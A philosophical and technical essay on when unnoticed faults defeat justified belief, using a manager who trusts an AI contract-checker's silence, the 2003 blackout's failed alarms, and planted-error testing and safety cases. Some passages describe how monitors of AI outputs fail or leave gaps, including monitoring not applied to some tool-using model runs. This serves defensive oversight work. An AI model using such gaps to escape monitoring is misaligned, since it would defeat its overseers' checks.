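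Their best counterexample resembles Pollock's case of two people who disagree about the rain. David, who is indoors, believes Edwina when she calls to say that it is raining. Then Fiona, whom he trusts just as much, calls to say that it isn't. On Lackey's account, Fiona's call can defeat his belief only if he ought to believe that it is not raining, but he ought to suspend judgement instead. The account would likewise imply that a rebutting flag is not a defeater for a manager who trusts the summariser and the checker equally.

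Lackey's second category is the doxastic defeater, a doubt or belief that a person actually has and that indicates that another of her beliefs is false or unreliable. Lackey holds that it need not be justified. Plantinga took a similar view of the man whose paranoia turned him against his friend. Graham and Lyons disagree. If a horoscope convinces a manager that the checker is broken, her beliefs no longer fit together and she has to give something up, but it should be the belief that came from the horoscope. They suspect that people are misled by sentences that begin "given that she believes". Given that someone believes a tank of piranhas is a hologram, she ought to be willing to put her hand in it, but it doesn't follow that putting her hand in it is rational.

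### Goldman's test

Reliabilists also need an account of defeat, and many want one that doesn't rely on notions such as evidence or justification. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism’s Troubles with Defeat*, illustrates the need for an account with the example of Consuela, who sees a red vase in good light. A normally reliable informant tells her that the vase is white and that a red light is shining on it. She ignores him. Her belief still comes from a reliable process, good eyesight in good light, yet most people think she is no longer justified.

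Alvin Goldman proposed the standard solution in 1979. A person's belief has a defeater if and only if some reliable process is available to her that would have left her without the belief, had she used it in addition to the process she actually used. Consuela's belief has a defeater because she could have taken her informant's word into account, and would then have stopped believing that the vase was red. Goldman had in mind processes such as recalling evidence and working out its implications. He excluded "gathering new evidence", since a belief can be justified even if further research would overturn it. So if the manager has forgotten an email about the checker, but would remember it after a moment's thought and stop trusting the silence, her belief has a defeater. If she never received the email, Goldman's account gives no reason to call her belief unjustified.

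Beddor gives a counterexample to each half of the test. Harry sees a tree and believes it is there. He is also very good at predicting what the philosopher Peter Unger, a sceptic in 1975, would have advised anyone to believe. Whenever it occurs to Harry that Unger would advise him to suspend judgement, he does so. If he had thought about Unger, he would have stopped believing the tree was there. By Goldman's test, Harry's belief is therefore unjustified, although he isn't thinking about Unger and has an excellent view of the tree.

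In the other counterexample, Clarence hears from Masha that her department will have a job opening. Victor, the head of the department, later tells him that budget cuts have cancelled it. Clarence hates Victor so much that nothing could make him believe Victor. Since no available process would have changed Clarence's mind, his belief passes the test, even though Victor's report has defeated that belief. A manager's belief would pass in the same way if she distrusted the checker so deeply that no flag could change her mind.

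In *Reasons for Reliabilism*, Beddor later conceded that Goldman's supporters can deal with Clarence. They can say that he tends to believe what people tell him, and that this tendency would have led him to drop the belief if hatred had not blocked it. But Beddor adds a problem about defeaters that are themselves defeated. Suppose the checker correctly flags an error, and then a trustworthy colleague mistakenly tells the manager that it was reading the wrong contract. The manager now has good reason to disregard the flag. But the process of believing the checker is still reliable, and she could still use it, so by Goldman's test the flag still defeats her belief.

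### Reasons, warrants and the unopened encyclopedia

For his own solution, Beddor defines a reason in reliabilist terms and then adopts Pollock's theory of defeat. A state such as a visual experience is a reason for a person to believe p if she has a reliable process that tends to produce the belief that p when it receives that state as input. This handles Harry's tree and the mistaken colleague. Simion objects that the definition doesn't require the input to have any bearing on the belief. She imagines a device that gives someone a random true belief from an encyclopedia whenever he sees a cow. The process is highly reliable, so by Beddor's definition seeing a cow would be a reason to believe any fact in the encyclopedia.

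Graham and Lyons concentrate on outputs and avoid the word "reason", because they think that perception can justify a belief without supplying reasons for it. They use "warrant", in a different sense from Plantinga's, to mean prima facie justification for believing something, whether or not one believes it. A person has a warrant for p if she has available a cognitive process that is good enough to justify beliefs and would probably output p if it worked only on states she is already in. She has a rebutting defeater for her belief if she has a warrant to believe that it is false, and an undercutting defeater if she has a warrant to believe that her warrants for it are inadequate.

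The definition covers what the process would deliver, but not how the person would react. Clarence's ability to understand reports would deliver "the search was cancelled", even if he refused to believe it. Harry's talent would deliver only a claim about Unger's advice, which gives him no warrant to think that there is no tree. Beddor suspects that the account may still share some of the problems of Goldman's, because both depend on what would happen if the person used a process she is not using.

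On this account, the more available a defeater is, the more it weakens a belief's justification. Chuck believes that he has never owned a weapon, but his parents once gave him throwing stars for his birthday. If he would remember them after three seconds' thought, his belief loses most of its justification. If he would remember them only after long concentration and several ninja films, it loses very little. The same would apply to a manager who had once read in a manual that the checker doesn't handle leases.

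Without the restriction to states she is already in, an encyclopedia that nobody has opened would give its owner warrants for everything in it. But the restriction also means that a flag that never reached the manager cannot be a defeater, and Simion thinks this is too lenient. Her example is Bill, a scientist so convinced that women have nothing to teach him that he stops listening when they speak. An expert called Mary gives him conclusive evidence that his experiment was seriously flawed. He hears none of it and goes on believing his result. Since Mary's words produced no state in Bill for any process to work on, Graham and Lyons have to say that his belief is still justified.

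### Can evidentialists count evidence the reader lacks?

Evidentialists face the same difficulty. According to Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who gave the view its best-known form, a belief is justified if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. The manager has the same evidence whether the checker is working or has crashed without her knowledge, so evidentialists must give the same verdict in both situations.

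In 1983 Hilary Kornblith argued that this is wrong in at least some cases. A young physicist presents his favourite hypothesis at a conference and is so impatient with criticism that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. He therefore has no evidence of it, but Kornblith thinks his ignorance is his own fault and makes his belief unjustified. Conee and Feldman reply that such cases usually involve a moral or professional failing rather than an unjustified belief. Simion answers that Bill's belief would be just as bad if he ignored all his colleagues, men included, so that prejudice played no part. She adds that a moral assessment of someone can differ from an assessment of how they handle evidence. Someone who cannot believe that a friend committed a crime, whatever the evidence, may be admirably loyal and still be handling the evidence badly. Beddor agrees that something is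 wrong with the physicist's state of mind as a whole, but doubts that it affects the justification of this particular belief.

Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, defends evidentialism by changing which evidence matters. He first considers counting all the evidence that bears on the person's situation, including evidence that she lacks but could get. Two of his examples show why he rejects this:

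- Sarah believes something she read in a tabloid. She could easily have learned that the paper is unreliable, and should have, but the columnist who wrote the piece happens to be excellent. The total evidence supports her belief, yet she was careless and lucky.
- Michael believes that people taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. He learned it at school, remembers seeming to confirm it as a child, and looks it up again in his old biology book. A quick web search would have told him that it is a common misconception. The total evidence is against him, but he was careful and unlucky.

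Graf thinks that Michael is justified and Sarah isn't. He therefore proposes that a person's belief is undefeated if and only if she has higher-order evidence (evidence about evidence) that the total relevant evidence favours the belief. She must also base the belief on that higher-order evidence, though not necessarily consciously. His example is a doctor who makes a diagnosis from a blood test. We expect her to know that such tests are reliable and that she is good at reading them, and we would blame her for diagnosing without that knowledge even if she turned out to be right.

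A monitor's silence fits this proposal well. The manager hasn't read clause 4, and the checker's silence is evidence about what she would find there. To use that evidence, she needs a reason to think the checker detects most errors, such as the lawyers' test of 1,000 summaries. If she has such a reason and relies on it, she is like Michael, and an overnight crash doesn't make her unjustified. If she just assumes that software works, she is like Sarah, and is unjustified even on days when everything is running.

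Graf's clause is weak because it requires only some sufficient higher-order evidence. Alice has years of experience with good eyesight, which supports the claim that her evidence about the accident is sound. If she bases her belief on that experience and disregards the optometrist, she appears to satisfy the clause. Graf could require her higher-order evidence as a whole to support the claim. But then a forgotten or inaccessible piece of evidence could make a careful person unjustified, and he introduced the clause partly to prevent that.

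### What the reader should have known

Goldberg accepts that missing evidence can destroy justification, and he explains this by what people are entitled to expect of one another. Simion illustrates Goldberg's view with Dr Jones, who is close to retirement and has stopped reading medical research. Jones still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, although it is now common knowledge that bacteria cause them. Patients and colleagues are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with his field, so his belief is unjustified. A patient whose doctor once told him that stress causes ulcers may still be justified in believing it.

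This explanation suits organisations that use monitors, because such organisations assign responsibilities. If the company has made the manager responsible for confirming each morning that the checker is running, she should have known about the crash, but she need not have known if this is the IT department's job. Simion objects that expectations can be bad. A society might find it convenient to expect people to distrust women's testimony, but meeting that expectation would not make anyone's beliefs justified. Similarly, a company in a hurry might expect its managers never to question an unflagged summary, but this policy would not improve their evidence. Goldberg can respond by counting only expectations that reliably lead to true beliefs. Simion answers that in a society that had shut women out of education, disregarding their testimony could turn out to be reliable, yet Bill would still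 not be justified in doing so. Graf makes a different objection. He reads Goldberg as holding people strictly liable for evidence they should have had, which gives no excuse to someone who took care and still missed it.

On Simion's own theory, a defeater for someone's belief is a fact that she is in a position to know and that lowers the probability of the belief on her evidence. The checker's crash meets the second condition, since learning of it would lower the probability that the unflagged summary is right from 98.8 to 95 per cent. An undisplayed flag also meets it and would lower the probability further, because only about 70 per cent of the flagged summaries in the lawyers' sample were right.

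The answer then depends on the first condition. For Simion, a person is in a position to know a fact if the knowledge-producing capacities of people like her could easily take it in. Nothing about human hearing prevented Bill from listening to Mary, so what she told him is a defeater. Simion distinguishes this from being in a position to come to know something. Someone could find out what is happening next door by walking over, but she can't see through the wall, so she isn't yet in a position to know it. The manager is in a similar position if she has to open a status page to learn of the crash. If the page is already open in front of her and she hasn't looked at it, the crash is a defeater.

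Dr Jones doesn't fit this easily, because he would have to look up the research. Simion says that keeping up to date is part of a doctor's proper functioning, and that a doctor who fails to do so violates an epistemic norm. This is plausible, but it extends "in a position to know" to facts that a person can learn only through further inquiry, which the example of the wall had excluded. Her verdict on Dr Jones seems to rest mainly on the norm attached to his role. Simion still has an advantage over Goldberg, because she doesn't count a norm as epistemic if it conflicts with producing knowledge. The hurried company's policy would therefore not protect its managers.

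Kelp (2022), in *Defeat and proficiencies*, starts from virtue epistemology, on which beliefs are attempts at truth or knowledge, and a belief is justified if it is a competent attempt. An archer who knows that a strong wind is blowing from the right, and still aims straight at the bullseye, shoots incompetently. She is using a real ability, but outside its range. Kelp thinks evidence against a belief works the same way. Someone who learns that most of the animals in a pen are disguised mules can no longer competently judge that one is a zebra just by looking at it.

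Kelp also gives the best argument that defeaters can work without being noticed. In Kelp's example, a sexist scientist hears his female colleagues' testimony against his belief and dismisses it, but the testimony still defeats his belief. If he then becomes more extreme and stops listening to them at all, their testimony must still defeat it, because it would be absurd if refusing to listen protected his belief. A manager who has trained herself not to look at the column where warnings appear should likewise be no better off than one who reads the warnings and ignores them.

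To explain such cases, Kelp introduces proficiencies, which are abilities whose function is to produce successes under certain conditions. For example, the ability to learn from testimony has the function of producing knowledge when somebody tells us something. On Kelp's account, the scientist's ability has failed to do this. Simion doubts this explanation. If the scientist cannot bring himself to believe women, then he lacks the proficiency, so no ability of his has malfunctioned. Kelp could reply that the scientist ought to have the proficiency, but would then need to explain why, and a theory based on the abilities people actually have doesn't obviously provide an answer.

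### Doubts about defeat

Graf lists Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Max Baker-Hytch and Matthew Benton among the philosophers who doubt that defeaters destroy knowledge at all. Their doubt starts from a problem that Consuela's case raises for reliabilists. Her eyes work as well after her informant speaks as before, and the vase really is red. If good eyesight gave her knowledge, it is hard to see how a false report could take it away. Reliabilists could redescribe her method as "trusting sight despite testimony that it is misleading", which sounds less reliable. Beddor objects that they would need a suitable redescription for every case of defeat, and that most people would call her method sight. Lasonen-Aarnio, Baker-Hytch and Benton criticise the redescription on similar grounds.

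The sceptics explain the intuition about Consuela by her bad epistemic habits. People who ignore credible warnings often keep believing falsehoods, so we are right to criticise her, even if the habit did no damage this time. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that someone can know something and still be unreasonable in believing it. A manager who ignored a false alarm about a correct summary might be an example.

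This explains our reaction to a manager who never considers whether the checker is running, because her habit is equally bad whether or not it is. But if people may act on what they know, as one popular norm implies, then on this view the manager who ignored the false alarm could cancel the contract, though most of us would want her to read clause 4 first. A sceptic would have to say that the norm is wrong or incomplete. The argument also mainly concerns knowledge, not justification. If being justified in a belief partly consists in having formed it by good habits, a sceptic who denies that warnings can destroy knowledge still allows that ignoring them can destroy justification.

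### What an unseen fault takes away

The four test cases are a crashed checker with a false summary, a crashed checker with a true one, a flag that never appeared on the screen, and a working checker that the company uses on unfamiliar leases. In each case, the manager has no reason to suspect a fault. The table shows whether she stays justified on each view, assuming she would be justified if nothing counted against her belief.

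| View | Dead monitor, false output | Dead monitor, true output | Undisplayed flag | Working monitor, unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lackey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conee and Feldman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goldman's test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beddor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graham and Lyons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kelp | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graf | If she has evidence that the checker works | If she has evidence that the checker works | If she has evidence that the checker works | If her evidence covers such leases |
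| Goldberg and Simion | Unless her role includes checking that it runs | Unless her role includes checking that it runs | Unless her role includes reading the checker's log | Unless her role includes knowing its limits |
| All available evidence counts | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sceptics about defeat | Yes, but perhaps a bad habit | Yes, but perhaps a bad habit | Yes, but perhaps a bad habit | Yes, but perhaps a bad habit |

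She is justified on most of the views, because only what she has in mind or in plain sight matters, and that includes no warning. Kelp's view gives the same result, because nobody has told her anything that she had the ability to take in. For Goldberg and Simion, even if she has neglected a duty, she loses only the support that came from the checker. The summariser's own record still supports her when the checker has crashed, so she stays justified if 95 per cent is enough.

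Only the view that all available evidence counts, which Graf considers and rejects, implies outright that the reader is unjustified in any of the cases. On that view, she is unjustified whenever the summary is false, because she could read clause 4, which contradicts it. Goldman's test would give the same results if it allowed her to gather new evidence. But the checker's crash hardly matters on the view Graf rejects, since the reader would be equally unjustified if the checker had been working and had missed the error. Whenever a reader can look up the answer, her justification would depend almost entirely on whether her belief is true.

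The theories still disagree about what the manager can lose because of a fault she hasn't seen. Goldberg and Simion hold that she can lose her justification, but only if finding the fault was her job. On a more traditional view, which fits the case of Henry among the imitation barns, she can lose only her knowledge. Graham and Lyons reject this kind of knowledge defeater. To deny that the manager with the crashed checker and the true summary knows that cancellation is free, they would need another reason, such as the part luck played in her being right. A sceptic about defeat could say much the same, since someone can deny that defeaters destroy knowledge without holding that every true belief is knowledge.

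Kelp's argument about the scientist who stops listening is a good reason to reject any theory based only on what the reader has noticed. But it supports less than it may seem to, because the scientist avoided the testimony himself, whereas the manager did nothing to avoid hearing about the crash. A manager who switches off the warnings because they annoy her is closer to the scientist. Simion's definition doesn't obviously cover her, since nobody can easily take in a warning that isn't on the screen. Kelp's reasoning, however, suggests that she has lost as much justification as someone who leaves the warnings on and ignores them.

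### A better monitor that nobody ran

Suppose the company also owns a slower checker that catches 98 per cent of errors, but the manager doesn't run it. The summary is wrong, and the slower checker would have flagged it. If Herbert is right about the spectacles, the mere existence of a better instrument doesn't undermine a belief formed with an adequate one.

Most of the theories give the same result, for related reasons. Goldman excludes new evidence, which directly rules out the slower checker. Beddor explains why the exclusion is necessary with an example from Jonathan Kvanvig, in which a competent person disagrees with you about something you know. You could ask her and believe her answer. If every unused source counted as available, her disagreement would defeat your belief even though you had never spoken to her. Graham and Lyons would compare the slower checker to the unopened encyclopedia,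 and for Simion the manager is only in a position to come to know what the checker would find.

It matters whether somebody has already run the slower checker. Graf describes an unopened letter that contradicts a woman's belief about where a friend is. If the letter is on her own desk, she should perhaps have read it. If it is on a colleague's desk, she could have read it but wasn't required to. If it is still at the post office, it isn't available to her. A report from the slower checker waiting in the manager's inbox is like the letter on the woman's own desk. If nobody has run the checker, the manager has missed no report, and any fault on her part lies in not having asked for one. Goldberg and Simion would find such a fault if her job included running the slower checker on every cancellation clause. Her reason for not running it may matter too. A manager who is afraid of what it would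 find resembles Kornblith's physicist more than a manager who is short of time does.

The slower checker can also affect her justification without examining this summary. Suppose she assumed that her usual checker caught 98 per cent of errors. Given the false alarms the lawyers found, an unflagged summary would then have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. She now reads that, in a trial on other summaries, the slower checker found many errors that her usual one had missed, and that her usual one catches only 80 per cent. The chance of error in her unflagged summary rises to 1.2 per cent, about ten times what she had thought. The trial report is an ordinary undercutting defeater for her trust in the silence, because it is evidence she has, and it can count as one on every theory that allows for defeaters.

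## When does a monitor's failure to fire show that it is broken?

Suppose the manager cancels the contract and the supplier sends an invoice for a cancellation fee. She opens clause 4 and finds that the summary was wrong, although the checker had put no warning beside it. Whether she can keep relying on the checker depends on why it gave no warning, and there are five main possibilities.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Malfunction or poor design? |
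|---|---|---|
| Outside coverage | The fee is in a separate price list that the checker does not open | Poor design, if the company needed that list checked |
| Ordinary miss | The checker gave the sentence a score just short of the threshold for a warning | Neither, if the threshold was a reasonable choice |
| Failure or drift | The checker crashed, or an update made it worse at cancellation clauses | Malfunction |
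| Lost flag | The checker raised a flag, but her screen did not show it | Malfunction of the warning system, although the checker itself worked |
| Ability it never had | The developer promised that it would catch any contradiction, but it only compares figures | Poor design, or a false claim by the developer |

Drift can also occur without any change to the checker. If suppliers start writing their cancellation terms differently, the checker may miss errors it used to catch. It still works as its developer specified, so the fault lies with whoever should have updated it. People may also disagree about whether a trained program has malfunctioned because they disagree about what it is for.

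How much to trust the checker's silence on other summaries depends on which explanation is right. An ordinary miss is no reason to trust it less, because the lawyers' figures already allow for one error in five getting through. If the checker crashed, its silence since the crash is no evidence that a summary is correct. If it could never detect errors about cancellation clauses, its silence was never evidence that a summary described those clauses correctly.

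### What one miss proves

A monitor is dead, as the term is used here, if no flag from it can reach anyone, because it has crashed or its flags get lost. The less likely a working monitor was to miss an error, the more strongly a miss suggests that the monitor is dead.

Say there was a 1 per cent chance that the checker was dead before the manager found the mistake. If the error was so obvious that a working checker catches 99 per cent of errors like it, the chance that the checker is dead rises to

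0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 50 per cent.

If the error was subtle, and a working checker catches only 20 per cent of errors like it, the 0.01 at the end of the formula becomes 0.8. The chance that the checker is broken then rises only from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. For an error of average difficulty, which a working checker catches 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises to about 5 per cent. The chance would reach 50 per cent only after 21 misses of subtle errors with no flags in between.

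The manager's sense of what is obvious may mislead her. A missing "not" is obvious to someone who has just read the clause, but a program that compares figures will never catch it. She needs to know how often the checker has caught similar errors in tests.

The 50 per cent figure also depends on the checker being either dead or as good as its developer claims. Suppose there was also a 5 per cent chance that it could never check cancellation clauses, although it flags other errors. After it misses an obvious error in such a clause, there is only about a 14 per cent chance that it is dead, and about a 72 per cent chance that it never had the ability. A flag on any later summary, even a false alarm, would show that the checker is not dead, but it might still be unable to check cancellation clauses.

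### What a run of silence proves

The manager can also become suspicious without finding a mistake. The checker flagged 13.5 per cent of all summaries in the lawyers' sample, so a long run without flags would be surprising.

| Silent results in a row | Chance of this run if the checker works | Chance that the checker is dead, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 44% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 93% |

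Most of the checker's flags were false alarms, which should continue even if the summariser has improved and every summary is now right. A working checker would still flag about 10 per cent of correct summaries, so it would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of staying silent on 50 in a row. Even if she were certain that the summaries had become perfect, this silence would raise the chance that the checker is broken to about 66 per cent.

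False alarms therefore help show that a monitor is working. If the checker raised no false alarms, it would flag only 4 per cent of summaries, and 50 silences in a row would raise the chance that it is dead to just 7 per cent. A monitor for rare and serious faults is even harder to judge by its silence. One that normally flags 1 output in 10,000 would have to stay silent for about 46,000 outputs in a row before the chance that it was dead reached 50 per cent.

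A run of silences can also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps a colleague now deals with the flagged summaries before they reach the manager, or her recent contracts all came from suppliers whose layouts cause no trouble. Other runs happen by chance. A company that checks 10,000 summaries a year should expect a working checker to produce about 17 runs of 30 or more silences, but only about one of 50 or more, so it could reasonably investigate every run that reaches 50. It should count runs across all its managers, because a manager who reads two summaries a week would take about six months to see 50.

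### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power cut hit an area of the United States and Canada that was home to about 50 million people, according to *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, traces the blackout to northern Ohio. The control room alarms at FirstEnergy, the utility there, had failed, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour.

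Operators can't watch every part of a power network at once, so they rely on software that sounds an alarm when equipment changes state or a measurement passes a safe limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting accurate measurements. The operators could have found the trouble by checking their screens one at a time, but they saw no reason to. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, although such systems can include one.

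At 14:41 the server that ran the alarms failed, and its programs moved automatically to a second server. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the second server failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server. Its startup diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. They would have discovered this if they had asked the operators whether alarms were coming through.

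Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and no alarm sounded. The neighbouring utility AEP had called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant and the organisations that coordinated the regional grid called later. The task force found that the operators used their outdated information to discount what callers told them. An operator told the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42. By about 15:46, cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron was the only measure that might have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late. At 16:06 another line failed and the blackout spread.

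Dismissing one call may have been reasonable. In an invented example, 90 per cent of such calls are correct, a working alarm system reports 99 per cent of line failures, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the alarms are dead. After one call about a line failure that triggered no alarm, the chance that the alarms are dead is only 8.5 per cent, and the caller is probably mistaken. After two calls about different failures it is 46 per cent, and after three it is 89 per cent. An operator would need to consider the calls together to conclude that the alarms have failed, because comparing each one separately with the silent alarms would lead to dismissing all three. FirstEnergy's operators also had reason to start with a figure above 1 per cent, because the alarm program had failed before.

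The Midwest ISO, which was responsible for coordinating grid reliability in the region, had silent monitors too, for other reasons:

- It used a program to estimate the state of the grid and a second one to warn of possible overloads. An analyst who was fixing an error turned off the trigger that ran the estimate every five minutes. He forgot to turn it back on, and went to lunch.
- Alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment did reach the control room. But they identified only a circuit breaker, and the operators had to look up which line it belonged to. They missed these alarms.
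- The first of the three FirstEnergy lines to fail was not among the key locations that the Midwest ISO monitored.

In one afternoon, the same organisation had a monitor that somebody had switched off, flags that were effectively lost, and a fault outside its coverage. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, not to events such as the failure of the alarm processor. The processor did malfunction, but the failure did so much harm because FirstEnergy had no way of learning about it.

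### Status signals, planted errors and test intervals

A later standard, NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, requires grid operators to be able to show that they have a monitor that notifies control-room staff when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals while it is running, and a watchdog raises an alarm when the signal stops. The rationale adds that the monitor should keep running when the alarm processor stalls.

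A status signal detects crashes, but it can't show that a running program still does its job. FirstEnergy's startup diagnostics correctly reported that the processes were running while the alarms remained frozen. A better test is to plant an error. To test the contract checker, someone at the company deletes the "not" from the sentence about cancellation in a correct summary, then sends the summary through the checker and on to a manager's screen in the usual way. If no warning appears, the company knows that either the checker missed the error or the display failed to show the warning. With an ordinary summary, it would have to read the contract to learn that there was an error to catch.

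Obvious errors are best for testing whether the checker works at all. If a working checker catches 99 per cent of them and its misses are independent, two misses in a row raise the chance that it is dead from 1 to 99 per cent. To test whether it is as good as its developer claims, the company needs more errors, as difficult as real ones. If the checker should catch 80 per cent of these but misses 10 out of 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a checker as good as claimed would miss 10 or more only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

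It also helps to keep an old set of planted errors and compare the checker's results on it with those on a new set. If the checker now misses errors that it used to catch, the program has changed or broken. If it still catches the old errors but misses similar ones planted in recent contracts, the contracts have probably changed. If it has never caught errors of a certain kind, it may never have been able to. The company has to remove the planted errors before anybody acts on them. Since people can plant only the kinds of error they think of, it also needs to examine some real outputs that the checker did not flag.

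Engineers also have to decide how often to run these tests on safety systems that are rarely needed. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the example of a storage tank with a separate safety system that shuts off the inflow if the normal controls fail. If the safety system breaks, nobody notices until the next test or until the tank starts to overfill.

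The calculation assumes that failures occur at a constant rate and that each test restores the system to full working order. Write λ for the failure rate and τ for the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the system is broken is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test, provided that λτ is small. So the average chance that the system is broken is about

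λτ / 2.

In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a component fails twice per million hours on average and is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours). The formula gives an average chance of about 0.9 per cent that it is broken when needed. They calculate that about 56 yearly tests will pass before one finds a failure, so a long run of passed tests is no reason to stop testing.

Software may fail much more often than this. If the contract checker crashes once every 100 days on average and the company plants an obvious error every two days, the average chance that the checker has crashed is 0.01 × 2 / 2, or 1 per cent, the starting figure used above. Hidden crashes then raise the chance that an unflagged summary is wrong only from 1.16 to 1.20 per cent. With weekly tests, the average chance that the checker has crashed would be 3.5 per cent.

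The formula is too optimistic if the test misses some failures. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems, treats these failures separately. Failures that the test can reveal last half a test interval on average, but the others can remain for the rest of the system's life, so for them the formula uses the whole lifetime in place of τ. If the yearly test in the lecture example reveals only 90 per cent of failures and the component stays in use for 20 years, the average chance that it is broken rises from 0.9 to about 2.5 per cent. More than two thirds of this comes from the 10 per cent of failures that the test misses, and more frequent tests would hardly reduce that part. For the same reason, a monitor whose heartbeat is checked every second still needs an occasional test with an error planted in a cancellation clause.

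None of these tests can find a fault in outputs that never reach the monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not applied it to all runs in which models used tools. A planted error in a monitored run would have produced a flag without revealing this gap. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a related problem, in which a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then wrote new tests and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

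OpenAI also introduced a rule that makes serious flags harder to miss. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages three teams. Unless the teams can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In Ohio, pages also went out, but the people who received them had no instructions that led them to warn the operators.

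### Defeaters in safety cases

Before anyone relies on a monitor, engineers can record doubts about it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines their use for the most advanced AI systems. If the argument relies on a monitor, it has to include the claim that the monitor works, and any reason to doubt this claim is a defeater.

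Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments, with funding from the British defence laboratory Dstl. They use Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. Their example is a self-driving vehicle with a sensor based on machine learning. Programs called guards watch for signs that the vehicle has left the conditions it can handle, and can make it slow down or stop. At workshops with outside experts, they collected defeaters for the claim that this arrangement is safe, including these:

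| Defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Nobody has properly validated the guard's measure of confidence | Independent review and analysis |
| The guard has missed faults | Improve it, or test more to learn its limits |
| The vehicle leaves its permitted conditions and the guard does not detect it | Define the conditions better, test, and restrict where the vehicle operates |
| The guard sometimes takes too long | Simplify it, and add an alert for when it is struggling |
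| The sensor and the guard find the same situations difficult | Use different input data and different computers, or allow for the dependence when estimating confidence |

Some of the responses improve the guard, some add evidence, and others reduce what the safety case claims. A company that finds its checker cannot detect omissions could similarly tell its managers that the checker's silence applies only to what a summary states. This would not catch more errors, but it would stop managers from concluding that nothing was left out.

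In these templates, the defeaters appear in the argument, next to the claim they threaten. The claim keeps its original level of confidence only if the responses to the defeaters leave no significant doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues consider exact methods for combining such doubts a research problem, and expect most safety cases to treat the doubts qualitatively. Their template deliberately does not cover who takes over when a guard fails. The Ohio blackout suggests that this omission is serious, since the IT staff knew about the server failures long before the operators did.

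Some of their advice is hard to apply to a monitor of language models. They keep machine learning out of the guards because a guard needs stronger assurance than the component it monitors, but a program that compares a summary with a contract can hardly avoid machine learning. They also describe a measure that makes small changes to an input and treats a stable answer as a good sign. It can detect when a model is under strain, but they warn against using it to detect unfamiliar inputs, because a model may give the same answer to those every time. A checker that used only this measure would not flag a summary that was consistently wrong.

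Even a conventional guard works only in a narrow range of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think that engineers can give strong assurance for automatic emergency braking in limited conditions, such as "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". Outside those conditions it may brake for no reason, and it does nothing about other dangers. A more ambitious guard could check each planned manoeuvre against the main system's picture of the road, but if that picture is missing a pedestrian, the guard will stay silent. A contract checker that works from the same bad scan as the summariser has the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding systems that work differently, but concede that it is hard to show how much this helps in any particular case.

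### What happens to beliefs formed before anyone noticed?

Suppose the manager learns on Friday that the checker crashed on Monday morning. Since then she has read and believed many unflagged summaries. The news undercuts the support those beliefs got from the checker's silence, but not the support they got from the summariser's own record, so the chance of error in each summary rises from 1.2 per cent back to 5 per cent. If a 95 per cent chance of being true is enough to justify a belief, she may keep them all.

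She may still need to treat them differently. With the costs assumed earlier, only the checker's silence had made it reasonable not to read the clauses where a mistake would cost between about 400 and 1,700 euros. She should now go back to the summaries of those clauses if there is still time to correct a mistake.

Some beliefs lose more of their support. If the checker's silence was her only reason for dismissing her colleague's warning about cancellation clauses, she should suspend judgement about those clauses until somebody reads them. If the company concluded from that week's few flags that the summariser was improving, it has lost its reason for thinking so.

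Beliefs she formed before Monday keep their support, provided she knows when the checker failed. Often nobody knows, but the checker must have been working when it raised its last flag, just as the last valid alarm in Ohio shows that the alarms were working until 14:14. For a summary she read after that flag, she has to allow for the possibility that the checker had already failed. If the checker was equally likely to be working or broken when the summary went through it, the chance of error is about 3.2 per cent.

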